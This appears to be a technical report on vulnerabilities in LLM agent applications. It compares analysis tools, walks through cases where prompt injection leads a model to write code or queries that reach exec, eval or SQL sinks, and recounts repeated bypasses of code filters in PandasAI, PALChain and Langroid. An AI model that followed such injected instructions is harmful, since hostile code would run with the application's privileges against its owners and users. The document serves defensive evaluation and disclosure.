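An agent often chooses its tool with a line like this:

`tools[reply["tool"]].run(reply["content"])`

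The model's reply contains the tool's name, so the code alone doesn't show which `run` function will be called. A static analyzer can link the call to every possible function and report many false paths, or leave the link out and miss real ones. LLMSmith has special rules for some indirect calls and handled six of the eight in a test by its own team.

The call to the model is another gap for static tools, which normally work out how a function's output depends on its input by reading the function's code. A model's behaviour isn't written in the application's code, so widely used tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep lose track of a user's text when it enters a prompt, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*. Treating every reply from the model as dangerous avoids this but causes many false alarms.

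Xu and colleagues instead classify each piece of text inserted into a prompt by how much of it survives in the reply, and in what form. If a model turns a product review into a score of 4, almost none of the review survives, whereas a phrase copied into a command survives completely. Their method scored 81.7% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of real paths found, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative and 47.5% for treating everything as dangerous. The researchers developed the categories from ordinary inputs, which is a weakness. A review containing an injected instruction might make the model return something other than a score, so text labeled "harmless" could still be dangerous.

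*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and starts the trace at the model's reply. The tool recognises 97 common functions that return a reply, and uses a language model to find others that developers wrote themselves. It traces forwards from the replies and backwards from 236 sensitive functions, and keeps the paths that meet. A language model then discards paths where the prompt is fixed or where the code seems to check the reply properly.

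TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found seven. Much of the difference comes from what each tool could analyse. LLMSmith could handle only the 22 code-injection flaws, of which it found 17 and TaintP2X found 18. AgentFuzz could analyse only 12 of the 35 flaws, of which it found seven and TaintP2X found ten. All three tools found the Vanna chart flaw. TaintP2X also found the LlamaIndex flaw that let SQL queries create files, a flaw the other two tools could not analyse.

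The team then ran TaintP2X on 4,772 public code repositories and reported 101 paths in 75 of them. These paths are only potential flaws. The team sent 40 of them to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five when the paper appeared. A separate table in the paper lists 78 correct results and 36 false ones for the complete tool, but the paper doesn't explain how these relate to the 101 paths. Filtering by the language model cut the false results from 168 to 36, but it also cut the correct ones from 95 to 78.

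### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer can find a flaw only if one of its inputs reaches the feature that contains it. If a tester installs Vanna with charts turned off, no question will lead to the `exec` call that draws them, however long the fuzzer runs, though a static tool would still list the call. The same problem arises when a feature needs a login, a particular uploaded file or a paid service that the test installation lacks, or when the agent doesn't call the right tool before time runs out.

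Triggering some flaws takes more than one conversation turn. AgentFuzz missed one in Devika, a coding agent, because the application stored the hostile text and passed it to the sink only during a second request. ChainFuzzer follows stored data between tools, but it found no reliable request for 175 of its 2,388 candidate sequences, so those remain untested.

The AgentFuzz team found the Devika flaw while checking what its tool had missed. They read the code at 83 of the places AgentFuzz had not flagged. Users couldn't influence 78 of them, effective checks protected another four, and the last was the Devika flaw. The paper reports that AgentFuzz found 97% of flaws, or 34 out of 35, but that assumes there were no others among the roughly 700 places nobody read. If the sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws and found closer to 80%. One case in 83 is too few for a firm estimate,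 and the true number missed could be as high as 50.

AgentFuzz's results also list no flaws in PandasAI or Vanna, though both had previously had serious ones. The paper doesn't give the versions tested and describes its 34 findings as previously unknown, so the team may have left out known flaws. An evaluator can make such a result more useful by first listing the sinks with a static tool, then running the fuzzer and marking any sink that no test reached as untested.

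### Why the results don't give the share of applications at risk

The table shows why these studies don't support a general claim such as "most AI agents can be hacked".

| Tool | How the researchers chose the sample | Affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Applications that used a vulnerable interface, or resembled ones that did | 17 of 51 | 33% |
| AgentFuzz | Popular open-source agents with a web service | 14 of 20 | 70% |
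| ChainFuzzer | Popular open-source agents that combine several tools | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| TaintP2X | Public repositories with at least 50 stars that both set up a model and contained a sensitive function | 75 of 4,772 | 1.6% |

Figures ranging from 1.6% to 95% can't describe one underlying rate. The first three teams looked where they expected flaws, and the highest figures come from agents with many tools and therefore many possible paths. TaintP2X's sample is much broader, but its figure counts repositories with a reported path, so it includes some false alarms and omits repositories whose paths the tool missed.

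Popularity on GitHub is also a poor guide to what companies use. A project can collect thousands of stars without anyone running it on a public server, and the private analytics tools that hold payrolls and customer records aren't on GitHub. A project's source code also doesn't show whether a particular company runs it in a sandbox.

The samples also overlap. Thirteen of ChainFuzzer's 20 applications were also in AgentFuzz's sample, and the LLMSmith team had examined six of the other seven. Only OpenClaw, a personal assistant, was new. The repeated findings are therefore better evidence that similar flaws recur in separately built products than of what share of products have them. To estimate that share, researchers would need a random sample of applications in actual use, with permission to test each one as its owner had installed it.

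## Deciding whether a risk is systemic or specific to one integration

Similar flaws in many products can have different causes. The products may all import one faulty library, their developers may have made the same common mistake independently, or the products may share a design that stays unsafe however carefully people write the code. An evaluator needs to identify the cause before recommending a repair, because correcting one line fixes some flaws but barely affects others.

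An integration-specific risk comes from one product's own mistake and ends when the developers correct it. A systemic risk comes from a shared design and so recurs in products that different people built separately. (Financial regulators use the same term for threats to a whole banking system, which is a different idea.)

### The cases side by side

The last column of this table gives a repair that should still work against new attacks, whether or not the developers chose that repair.

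| Case | Source | What the model writes | Execution sink | Check that failed | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandasAI | Question box | Python to analyse a table | `exec` | Lists of permitted modules and functions | A sandbox |
| LlamaIndex, pandas queries | Question box | Python to analyse a table | `exec` | Restrictions on the text of the code | A sandbox |
| LlamaIndex, SQL queries | Question box | A database query | SQLite | None | SQLite's authorizer |
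| Vanna | Question box | Python to draw a chart | `exec` | A function with "sanitize" in its name | A standard chart, or a sandbox |
| Semantic Kernel, hotel search | Chat message | A city name | `eval` | A list of dangerous names | Comparing the two values directly |
| Semantic Kernel, file download | Any text the agent reads | A script, and the path for saving it | Windows, which runs the saved script at sign-in | None | Withholding the download function from the model |
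| Langroid | Question box | A calculation on a table | pandas' `eval()` | None at first, then a filter | A choice of column and operation, or a sandbox |
| AutoGen Studio | A web page | Nothing that runs | A local service that starts programs | A login check that the service skipped | Requiring the login |

The hotel search resembles PandasAI in every column except the last. In both, text from the model reaches a Python function that runs it. But a simple search doesn't need to evaluate text as code, so Semantic Kernel's developers could remove that step without users noticing. PandasAI's developers can't do the same, because their product works by running the model's code.

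AutoGen Studio is there for contrast, because the model wrote nothing that ran.

### Three levels of cause

Some risks come from the settings of one deployment. A company might add an unsafe module to PandasAI's permitted list, leave the sandbox off, or connect the application to a database account that can read the payroll. The company's administrator can correct these settings without changing anyone else's installation.

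Other flaws lie in a shared component. When Microsoft's developers accidentally offered the download function to the model, every application using the plugin in an affected .NET version had the same problem, and upgrading fixed it in all of them. Microsoft (2026) calls such flaws a "systemic risk" because one mistake in a popular framework affects so many applications. Semantic Kernel alone has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub, which are roughly bookmarks. The term is reasonable, but it describes how far a flaw spreads, and a single release can still fix a component flaw that reaches thousands of products.

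The root cause is a design that runs the model's output with the application's own privileges, rather than any single line of code. PandasAI's maintainers corrected several lines, but each time the generated code still ran in a process that could read the application's files.

One incident often has causes at all three levels. PandasAI ran generated code in its own process (design) and let that code edit the list of functions it was allowed to use (component), and an installation might be on a public website with a powerful database account (deployment). An evaluator can separate the causes by imagining each one corrected in turn and asking what an attacker could still do. If the list moved to another process, the attacker would look for a different gap in the filter. If the account had fewer rights, hostile code would still run but would read less. If the code ran in a well-configured sandbox,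 the editable list would hardly matter.

### NVIDIA's argument, premise by premise

NVIDIA concludes from its review of PandasAI that the problem is "a systemic pattern" and not specific to one library. Its argument rests on four premises:

1. The model follows instructions from untrusted input, so the code it writes is untrusted.
2. The application runs that code in its own environment, without isolation.
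3. Sanitisation can't reliably make the code safe, because attackers can find forms that the filter's developers didn't predict.
4. Many separately built applications work this way.

NVIDIA infers that similar vulnerabilities will surface across the industry and that developers need to contain the code instead of trying to clean it.

Every case in the table supports the premise that model-written code is untrusted, except AutoGen Studio, where the model wrote no code. JFrog calls the underlying problem a "by-design weakness". Tests of DB-GPT with different models showed that better models reduce the danger only unevenly. The premise fails where no outsider can influence the input.

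Developers choose whether to isolate generated code. PandasAI's second version, Vanna, Langroid and Semantic Kernel's search all ran the model's text in the application's process, whereas DB-GPT and Pigment's agent use containers. NVIDIA allows for this difference by limiting its claim to systems without execution boundaries. The argument therefore shows only that running generated code without isolation is unsafe.

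Developers seldom add isolation after someone reports a flaw. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues examined 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent applications. Developers had tried to fix 159 of them, using sanitisation for 93 and an isolated environment for two. Isolation wouldn't fix many of the flaws, such as missing permission checks, but two is still very few when 48 of the flaws were code injection.

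**Unreliable sanitisation.** Several other teams have had the same experience as PandasAI's. PALChain, a LangChain module, answers reasoning and arithmetic questions by running Python that the model writes. As Shen and colleagues recount, it ran the code unchecked at first. After researchers reported this, LangChain's developers parsed the code into a syntax tree and banned certain imports and function names. Researchers got past the ban with an import function missing from the list. After the developers added it, researchers used Python's features for inspecting its own objects, and the developers banned those names too. Eventually a developer conceded that they couldn't claim the change stopped arbitrary code execution, and the team moved PALChain into a package marked as experimental.

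*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter version of the same sequence at LlamaIndex. LlamaIndex first patched its pandas query engine to reject code with certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names, and attackers then wrote code without them.

Langroid's developers added a filter to `TableChatAgent` and later fixed a way around it, but a third flaw was then found in the same agent and in a feature called `VectorStore`. Averlon's *CVE-2026-54769* lists versions before 0.65.2 as affected. The flaw applies when the `full_eval` setting is on. Python's `eval` takes two collections of names that the code may use, one global and one local. Langroid emptied the local collection to confine the code, but Python automatically adds its built-in functions to the global one, so the code could still reach them.

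NVIDIA's premise is well supported for general Python but goes too far for narrower languages. The LangChain developer who gave up on PALChain's filter objected to filters that block known dangers, and distinguished them from filters that allow only listed kinds of syntax. Allowing only listed syntax would have made PALChain much less useful, but it suits a hotel search, which needs only comparisons and a little arithmetic. Semantic Kernel's fix takes this approach, though it is still uncertain whether the fix will last, because the framework continues to evaluate text.

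NVIDIA's article gives one detailed case, so most of the evidence that the risk affects many applications has to come from elsewhere. In separate advice based on several years of assessments, NVIDIA lists running `exec` or `eval` on model output among the most serious and recurring problems. In its 2026 assessments of agents, NVIDIA found the same main failures "regardless of the framework or harness used". Neither account gives counts.

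Shen and colleagues found that the most common single cause of the flaws in their collection was an application passing the model's output to a tool without properly checking it, which accounted for 52 of the 221 flaws. The automated searches also found such paths in separately built agents, although their samples can't be used to estimate the share of all products that have them. The premise requires only that the pattern recurs, and these findings are enough to establish that.

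The four premises support NVIDIA's prediction. Within months of the article's publication in November 2025, researchers had reported new flaws of this kind in Semantic Kernel, Langroid and the third version of PandasAI. The prediction was fairly safe, since much of the evidence for it already existed.

The premises don't fully support NVIDIA's further claim that containment is "the only scalable solution". SQLite's authorizer and a direct comparison of two city names are lasting repairs, and neither is a sandbox. Shen and colleagues list poor scalability among the drawbacks of containers, because they doubt that a service with millions of users could create one for every session. NVIDIA is concerned with the number of possible attacks and Shen and colleagues with the number of users, so both points can be true of the same product. NVIDIA's conclusion still seems right for applications that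 must run general Python.

### Five questions to ask about a flaw

An evaluator can use the following questions to judge how far a flaw is likely to extend beyond the product where it was found. The questions are drawn from the cases above and are not an established test.

1. Does the flaw survive a change of model? A stub like NVIDIA's answers this quickly.
2. Does it survive a change of library? The evaluator can rebuild the feature with a competing library and repeat the same harmless test.
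3. Does it survive a block on the known payload, meaning the particular hostile text or code that first worked? The evaluator should try several variants.
4. Has it appeared in separately written code? Two products that import the same library count as one.
5. Does a safe configuration keep the feature? Turning on a sandbox usually does. Turning off charts altogether does not.

No single answer is decisive. Most ordinary software bugs remain after a change of model because the model didn't cause them. They can also remain after a first repair. Of 300 repairs that Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined across LLM projects, 24 were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. Path traversal was the largest group.

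Path traversal also recurs in separately written code. The same study found 130 cases, but none needs an AI-specific explanation, and a correct check of the full path fixes each one. Recurrence is therefore good evidence of a systemic risk only if the design would still be unsafe after a developer fixed every known mistake.

The question about configuration is more about the remedy. If the feature still works under a safe setting, a company can act at once without waiting for the industry to change. Otherwise, the owner has to give up the feature or accept the risk.

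The table applies the questions to PandasAI, which is fairly clear, and to two harder cases.

| Question | PandasAI | Semantic Kernel's hotel search | A false document given to a data agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a change of model? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Survives a change of library? | Yes, if the new library also runs code unconfined | No, if the new library compares values directly | Yes, in most of the systems tested |
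| Survives a block on the known payload? | Yes | Yes, until the developers listed what was allowed | Yes |
| Appears in separately written code? | Yes | The exact bug, no; the habit behind it, yes | Yes |
| Does a safe configuration keep the feature? | Yes, with the sandbox | Yes, with a replacement filter | Only partly |

NVIDIA's stub shows that the flaw in PandasAI doesn't depend on one model. Switching to LlamaIndex's pandas query engine or Vanna's charts would have brought the same problem, and new payloads kept working after earlier ones were blocked. The evaluator can call the risk systemic and still report the editable permission list as a bug in PandasAI. The systemic label is no reason to delay adopting the sandbox, which preserves most of the feature, apart from packages or connections it doesn't provide.

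The answers conflict for Semantic Kernel's hotel search because the case contains two problems. The first, missing protection around the city name, was a mistake in one framework, and developers who compare values directly avoid it. The second, the wider habit of evaluating an argument that a model wrote, also appears in Langroid, and Microsoft reports "structurally similar" flaws in other companies' frameworks, though it doesn't name them there.

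Two separate findings would be more useful than a single label, one giving the affected versions and the other describing the use of `eval` and where else to look for it. If the evaluator writes only "systemic", the owner may not realise that upgrading Semantic Kernel to version 1.39.4 fixes the known attack, and if the evaluator writes only "Semantic Kernel bug", the company may not check its own tools for calls to `eval`.

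In the false-document case, an outsider uploads a memo that contradicts the database, and the agent treats the memo as correct. No hostile code runs, so NVIDIA's argument doesn't apply, and the flaw would be awkward to describe as an ordinary software vulnerability. It still meets the definition of a systemic risk. Wang and colleagues found it in products from different developers, and there is no fixed payload to block because any plausible memo might work.

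They attribute the problem partly to an unstated preference for one form of evidence over another. An agent that ignored every uploaded document would be safe from this attack but would lose the background information those documents provide. The explicit priority rules they recommend would let the agent use more of that information, though a trusted colleague's memo can still be wrong.

Two of the answers for this case are less certain than they appear in the table. Wang and colleagues changed the model in only one of their six systems. Success rates for misleading attacks also varied widely between the systems, so the details of each product matter a good deal.

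### How LiLCVE decides whether a model was necessary

A narrower question is whether an attacker needs a language model at all. Ma and colleagues answered it thousands of times while building LiLCVE, the collection of flaws they used to test repair agents. They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as one triggered by "the action of LLMs", and elsewhere say that exploiting it must involve a model.

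Their definition covers three kinds of action. The model may produce something that other software runs, such as code or a database query, choose a tool or write its arguments, or produce output that other software displays or interprets unsafely. The definition excludes a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running language models, because a malicious model file could run code while the library was loading it, before the model had produced any output.

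To find candidates, Ma and colleagues started with the 230 open-source components that Huntr, the bug-bounty service, listed as targets. They searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in those components and had 2,888 left after removing duplicates. Five security researchers, each with more than three years' experience, then classified every one independently. For each flaw they:

1. identified what an attacker could control and whether the flaw had anything to do with LLMs;
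2. reconstructed the attack, following the attacker's input, the model's output and any tool calls to the vulnerable operation;
3. decided whether the flaw met the definition.

They settled disagreements by discussion and left any flaw without enough evidence out of the LLM-in-the-loop group. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before discussion, which would have shown how clear the definition is in practice.

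People had to read the records because the official categories are unreliable for this purpose. Shen and colleagues point out that the catalogue filed PandasAI's synthetic-table flaw under missing authorisation, although the flaw let attackers run code.

Only 116 of the 2,888 flaws were related to LLMs under the researchers' definition, and 41 of those required a model to act. These 41 fall into five groups.

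| What the model contributes | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Code or an expression that the application runs | 20 |
| A database query that the application runs | 7 |
| A choice of tool, or the tool's arguments | 7 |
| Text or web content that the application displays unsafely | 4 |
| Output that other software parses or passes on unsafely | 3 |

Generated code and expressions account for almost half, which fits NVIDIA's concern. But they aren't the whole problem, since a Python sandbox would do little about most of the other 21.

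Some flaws are hard to classify under the definition. An attacker can reach Semantic Kernel's search flaw through a chat box, where the model is necessary, or through an application that accepts whole filters, where it is irrelevant. The flaw might therefore meet the definition if the test is "triggered", but not if exploitation "must" involve a model. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by classifying each route separately.

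A model's involvement does not by itself make a risk systemic. An attacker needed the model to call Semantic Kernel's download function, but the cause was one misplaced label. LiLCVE shows where models take part in attacks, but someone still has to judge whether the cause lies in one product or in a shared design.

### How severe the 41 flaws are

Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% (21) have the highest severity rating, critical. The paper gives two different comparisons with other vulnerabilities:

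| Where in the paper | Gap from other flaws in LLM projects | Gap from conventional software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 15.5% | 30.3% |
| Main results | 28.8% | 35.1% |

The paper's abstract and main results give different figures for how often flaws are rated critical, and the paper doesn't explain why. The main results are averages over several collections of vulnerabilities. The abstract may use a different set of collections or figures from an earlier draft. In both versions, LLM-in-the-loop flaws are rated critical more often. The size of the gap is unclear, and for flaws in other LLM projects one figure is nearly twice the other.

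The 51.2% is also imprecise. Even if the 41 flaws were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 37% and 66%. The sample isn't random, because Huntr pays for discoveries in the components it lists, which gives researchers a reason to look there and to look for serious flaws. The sample also omits commercial products with private code and flaws that developers fixed without a public record. The team left out unclear cases, so 41 is probably an undercount even for the components it searched.

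The rating describes the worst likely effect of a flaw, not what happened at any particular company. A flaw rated critical may do little harm if the affected code runs inside a locked-down container.

### If most flaws in AI projects are ordinary

A sceptic could reasonably say that models get too much attention. Only 1.4% of the flaws that Ma and colleagues collected needed a model, and they report an even lower share, 11 of 1,229, in an earlier collection. Wang, Zhao and colleagues linked 28 of their 529 vulnerabilities, about 5%, directly to untrusted model output. A company that protects its generated code but leaves its administration page without a login has its priorities wrong.

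Shen and colleagues get a much higher figure, classifying 82 of their 221 flaws (37%) as specific to agents. Part of the difference comes from their broader definition, which includes flaws in loading prompt files and background documents. A larger part probably comes from their sample of popular agent applications. The other collections include tools for training models and storing data, many of which never run a model's output. A low percentage in those collections therefore doesn't mean the risk is low for a product that answers every question by running new code.

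The sceptic's figures are useful for dividing a security budget across a whole AI department, which needs path checks, logins and updates as much as any other software team. For a single analytics application, the trace is a better guide. In Shen and colleagues' collection, code injection was the most common type of flaw and had the highest average severity, 9.24 out of 10.

Ordinary flaws also make the systemic ones worse, as the hole in PandasAI's filter did, so fixing them is useful even if the design will need attention later.

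### If "systemic" becomes an excuse

The other objection is that vendors can use the word "systemic" to avoid responsibility, by arguing that no one company has to fix a problem the whole industry has. Shen and colleagues quote developers who come close to saying this. After a report that a hostile question could make LlamaIndex delete a database table, one of its developers replied, "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL", and added that people building on the library were responsible for using it safely. A developer of Langflow, a tool for assembling LLM applications, argued that even a sandbox would not be enough and that administrators should not let clients run code.

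These replies are partly right, since a library's developers don't know whether it will run on a laptop or a public website, and nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. But the LlamaIndex developer's "always" is too strong, because a read-only database account would have saved the table.

A vendor also controls its defaults, even when it can't change the design. LangChain's data-frame agent requires the developer to accept the risk first, but version 3 of PandasAI doesn't, even though the two share a design.

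Vanna is a stronger example. Its developers responded to the chart flaw with a guide, and Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package* (2024) listed every version as affected, with no fixed version available. The developers could have done better without solving prompt injection by making the guide's standard chart the default.

Fixes that users must configure themselves often go unconfigured. Shen and colleagues found 12 flaws whose fixes protect an application only if its owner configures them correctly, and they doubt that many owners know how.

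An evaluator can keep the label "systemic" from excusing a product's default by reporting that default as a separate finding, which remains true however many other products have the same design. For PandasAI, the finding might read: "If the developer installs the main library and changes nothing, generated code runs with the application's full permissions. The maintainers can prevent this by requiring either a sandbox or an explicit decision to go without one."

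## Reporting and scoring a flaw that many products share

Evaluators usually report flaws through two public systems. The CVE list gives each flaw an identifier, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10. Companies use both to decide what to repair first. Both systems cover flaws in a particular product or piece of code. NVIDIA's broader finding, that products are unsafe if they run model-written code without isolation, isn't tied to one product version, and no single owner could fix it.

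### How the CVE programme counts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses "in a Product". Every CVE record must name at least one product that is affected or might be. PandasAI's faulty filter can therefore have a record, but the design that PandasAI shares with other products can't have one of its own.

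CVE numbering authorities, the organisations that assign identifiers, should give separate identifiers to flaws that developers can fix independently, and a single identifier if they can't tell whether independent fixes are possible. The table shows how the rules apply when several products or reports are involved. The rules don't apply retroactively, so the older cases are only illustrations.

| Situation | Identifiers | Example |
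|---|---|---|
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code. | One, which the products share | Applications that include an affected version of PandasAI |
| Separately written products have similar flaws. | Normally one for each product | PandasAI's filter and Semantic Kernel's hotel search |
| A product makes unsafe use of another product's feature, but a safe way exists. | One for each vulnerable product | An application that runs LangChain's data-frame agent on an unprotected server |
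| Nobody can use the feature or specification safely. | One for all the products | A communication standard that requires an insecure step |
| Two people report the same flaw. | One | Vanna's chart code |

The catalogue's rule for features with no safe use is the closest it comes to giving a design its own entry. Running generated code doesn't fall under that rule, because a sandbox makes it reasonably safe. The catalogue therefore lists the risk only as separate entries, and readers have to notice the pattern themselves.

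Vanna's chart flaw has two identifiers because two researchers reported it through different organisations. Numbering authorities should now ask whether a person has already requested an identifier elsewhere. If a flaw still receives two identifiers, they can merge the records and reject one, after considering which came first and which is better known.

The number of CVEs is a poor measure of how common a design is. Numbering authorities should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so the internal workflow where NVIDIA found the flaw would not get one. When a repair is incomplete, they may assign a new identifier or reuse the old one. NVIDIA's second proof of concept against PandasAI shares an identifier with the first, while Langroid's `TableChatAgent` has separate identifiers for flaws found before and after a repair.

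Some of these flaws could be harder to record because, under one rule, a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. A vendor could use this rule to dismiss every new bypass of its code filter. But the rule has an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective, and NVIDIA argues roughly that about filtering general Python. The vendor would have a better case if its filter were an extra check in front of a working sandbox.

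The programme also allows for changes in what people consider acceptable. CVE Program mentions plain-text network protocols, which were once normal and can now count as vulnerabilities. Running model-written code without isolation might also come to count as a vulnerability, although each product would probably still need its own record.

### Naming the weakness

A design-level finding fits better into the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which catalogues types of weakness across products. The records for PandasAI and Semantic Kernel's search flaw both use CWE-94, code injection. VulDB's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI 2.4.0 Natural language Processing code injection* defines this weakness as a product building code from input that outsiders can influence, without properly neutralising the parts that could change what the code does.

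This definition describes Semantic Kernel's unquoted city name very well. It fits PandasAI less well, because the model writes the whole program, leaving no fixed code around it to protect. A developer who used the definition as a repair guide might also write another filter.

CWE has two newer entries written for generative AI. CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly validate a model's output, and CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from untrusted input without separating it from the developer's instructions. A CVE record may list several weakness types, so a report on PandasAI could reasonably list CWE-94 for the code execution and CWE-1427 for the prompt injection.

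OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also separates these problems. Its 2025 list for LLM applications has separate entries for prompt injection (LLM01) and improper output handling (LLM05), which covers passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks. Its list for agents has an entry for unexpected code execution (ASI05). sv0's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026) uses that label for a flaw in Langflow, the tool for assembling LLM applications. Readers of a report that gives only the prompt-injection label may choose the wrong fix.

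### Scoring a library without knowing who uses it

The same PandasAI flaw could expose a company's payroll or merely inconvenience an analyst working on her own laptop. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, tells assessors to score a library for the "reasonable worst-case" use and, where possible, to state their assumptions. In its example, the assessor of an image-conversion library should assume that a program passes it unchecked images from the network and runs it with high privileges.

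The maker of a product that includes the library should then calculate a new score for that product. If the product never calls the faulty function, its score is 0.

PandasAI's score is 9.8. The ratings behind it mean that an attacker can act over a network, with low complexity, without a login and without another person's help. The harm stays within the same security authority (roughly, the system that controls the component's permissions), and the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. CVSS turns the ratings into two numbers:

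`impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87`

`exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89`

Each 0.44 comes from one of the three high losses. The last four factors in the second line represent network access, low complexity, no login and no help from another person. The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8.

CISA, the United States government's cybersecurity agency, provided the score, according to CIRCL's copy of the full record, *CVE-2024-12366 (GCVE-0-2024-12366)* (2025). The CERT Coordination Center, which assigned the identifier, didn't provide a score. The record doesn't state any assumptions about how an application uses PandasAI. It lists only version 2.4.0 as affected, but the CERT Coordination Center describes the flaw in 2.4.3 and earlier, so a scanner that relied on the record alone could miss vulnerable installations.

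### The same flaw in two installations

If a company puts a box for questions about sales on a public website and runs PandasAI in a process that can reach its database, CISA's ratings fit the installation and the score stays at 9.8. Marking the data as especially important wouldn't raise the score, because CVSS caps the impact and this flaw's impact is already almost at the cap.

Another company uses the same version for an internal tool. The library's base score is still 9.8, but the company can calculate an environmental score, which adjusts the ratings for local conditions. The adjustments in this table are cumulative.

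| Local condition | Rating that changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base score) | None | 9.8 |
| Only the company's secure network can reach the tool. | Attack vector, from network to adjacent | 8.8 |
| Staff must log in. | Privileges required, from none to low | 8.0 |
| A sandbox limits what the code can read, change or disrupt. | All three losses, from high to low | 5.5 |

The sandbox lowers the score more than the network restriction and login combined. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends checking that a control works before lowering a score because of it. For this tool, that means running harmless test code in the sandbox that tries to reach the payroll and an outside address.

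The calculation covers only an attack through the question box. A supplier who can write to a table that the tool reads needs no login or connection to the company's network. Someone at the company still has to ask a question, and FIRST's guidance would probably classify the attack as "local" because the hostile data reaches PandasAI through another system. These ratings give a score of 7.8 without the sandbox and 5.3 with it. The company should score each source separately, since a firewall that blocks one attacker may not stop another.

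A report should state which kind of score it gives. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) introduced the labels CVSS-B for a base score and CVSS-BE for one with environmental adjustments. Scores also change between CVSS versions. In version 4.0, a flaw with ratings much like PandasAI's has a base score of 9.3, which falls to 8.7 when adjusted for a firewall.

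Small differences between products' CVSS scores mean little. MITRE lists Semantic Kernel's search flaw at 10, but the accompanying ratings give 9.9. Those ratings assume that the attacker has a login and can cause harm beyond the vulnerable component. The difference between that flaw's score and PandasAI's 9.8 mostly reflects the two assessors' assumptions. CVSS also doesn't measure how many products share a flaw, so systemic risk doesn't raise any product's score.

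### Who is responsible when code execution is optional

LangChain's data-frame agent runs model-written Python only after the developer turns on `allow_dangerous_code`, so LangChain can reasonably call this intended behaviour. Under the CVE rules, a well-documented change to a non-default setting by an authorised user should not normally count as a vulnerability. If a developer turns on the option and puts the agent on a public website, the flaw is in the developer's application.

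Langflow put another product between that option and the people it affects. Its CSV Agent answers questions about a CSV file, a common format for tables. A user connects it to a chat box and a model, then specifies the file. NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* explains that before version 1.8.0, Langflow always turned on LangChain's option. GCVE quotes the line responsible:

`"allow_dangerous_code": True,  # hardcoded`

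An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to run Python and operating-system commands on the server. The person who built the application had no setting to disable this code execution. Langflow's programmers had received LangChain's warning and accepted the risk on their users' behalf.

The CVE names Langflow. GCVE (2026) dates it to 26 February 2026 and also classifies it as CWE-94. OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (2026) gives it the same ratings and 9.8 score as PandasAI's flaw. Naming Langflow seems right, because its developers made the choice and could have put the agent in a sandbox. A Langflow developer had earlier argued that administrators shouldn't let clients run code, but administrators can't follow that advice unless they know that a component for reading tables runs code.

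LangChain's opt-in still doesn't show whether a developer has isolated the code, because anyone who wants the feature has to enable it, whether the application runs in a locked-down container or alongside payroll data. LangChain could require a sandbox by default and keep the present option for developers who choose to go without one. But LangChain can't always tell whether the whole application already runs in isolation, so some developers would have to state this themselves.

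A clear warning doesn't by itself justify a low CVSS score either. Assessors should assume the vulnerable setting if it is reasonable. FIRST's example of an unreasonable setting is a non-default one that the vendor says nobody should ever use. `allow_dangerous_code` hardly fits that description, because the agent can't work without it. The word "dangerous" in its name is therefore not enough to justify a low score for a product that turns it on for users.

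The people who run Langflow share some responsibility because they decide who can open the chat box and what the server can reach. But they can only decide well if Langflow's developers tell them what the component does.

### What to put in the report

A report on a shared flaw should separate the instance found in one product from the claim about the shared design, because different people must check each. For the instance, the evaluator gives the trace, the affected versions and settings, and a harmless proof of concept. The report should list all the ratings that make up the score and the assumptions behind them. For PandasAI, one assumption might be that strangers can reach the question box.

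The design claim should be specific enough for someone to disprove. An example is "If a product runs model-written Python with the product's own permissions, anyone who can influence the model's input may be able to use those permissions." The evidence could include a stub test, fixes that attackers bypassed, and the same result in separately written products. The evaluator should name the exceptions, such as a product that runs the code in an effective sandbox. If the evaluator has tested only one product, the report should describe the wider claim as a suspicion.

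The evaluator can warn other developers by describing the type of flaw without publishing an attack. When one attack combines several flaws, FIRST suggests that assessors may list the general types involved, which warns users without necessarily giving attackers new ideas. A maintainer can learn what to look for from a description such as "Code can reach unlisted modules through permitted ones", and the exact hostile code can stay in a restricted appendix.

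The CERT Coordination Center's notice on PandasAI covers both the flaw in that product and the design behind it, but says less about repairs. CERT leaves users to choose their own security settings and asks nothing of the developers of similar products. The table gives a fuller set of requests.

| Who receives the request | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The library's maintainers | Refuse to run generated code until the developer supplies a sandbox or explicitly declines one. | Install the library with default settings and run the stub. |
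| The maker of a product that uses the library | Supply the sandbox, or leave the feature off and explain the risk to whoever turns it on. | Set up the product as a new customer would, then repeat the test. |
| The company that runs the product | Upgrade, and limit the account, the network and the data within reach. | Run harmless code that tries to go beyond those limits. |
| Developers of similar products | Look for the same path from a model's output to an execution sink. | Run an equivalent stub in each product, with its owner's permission. |

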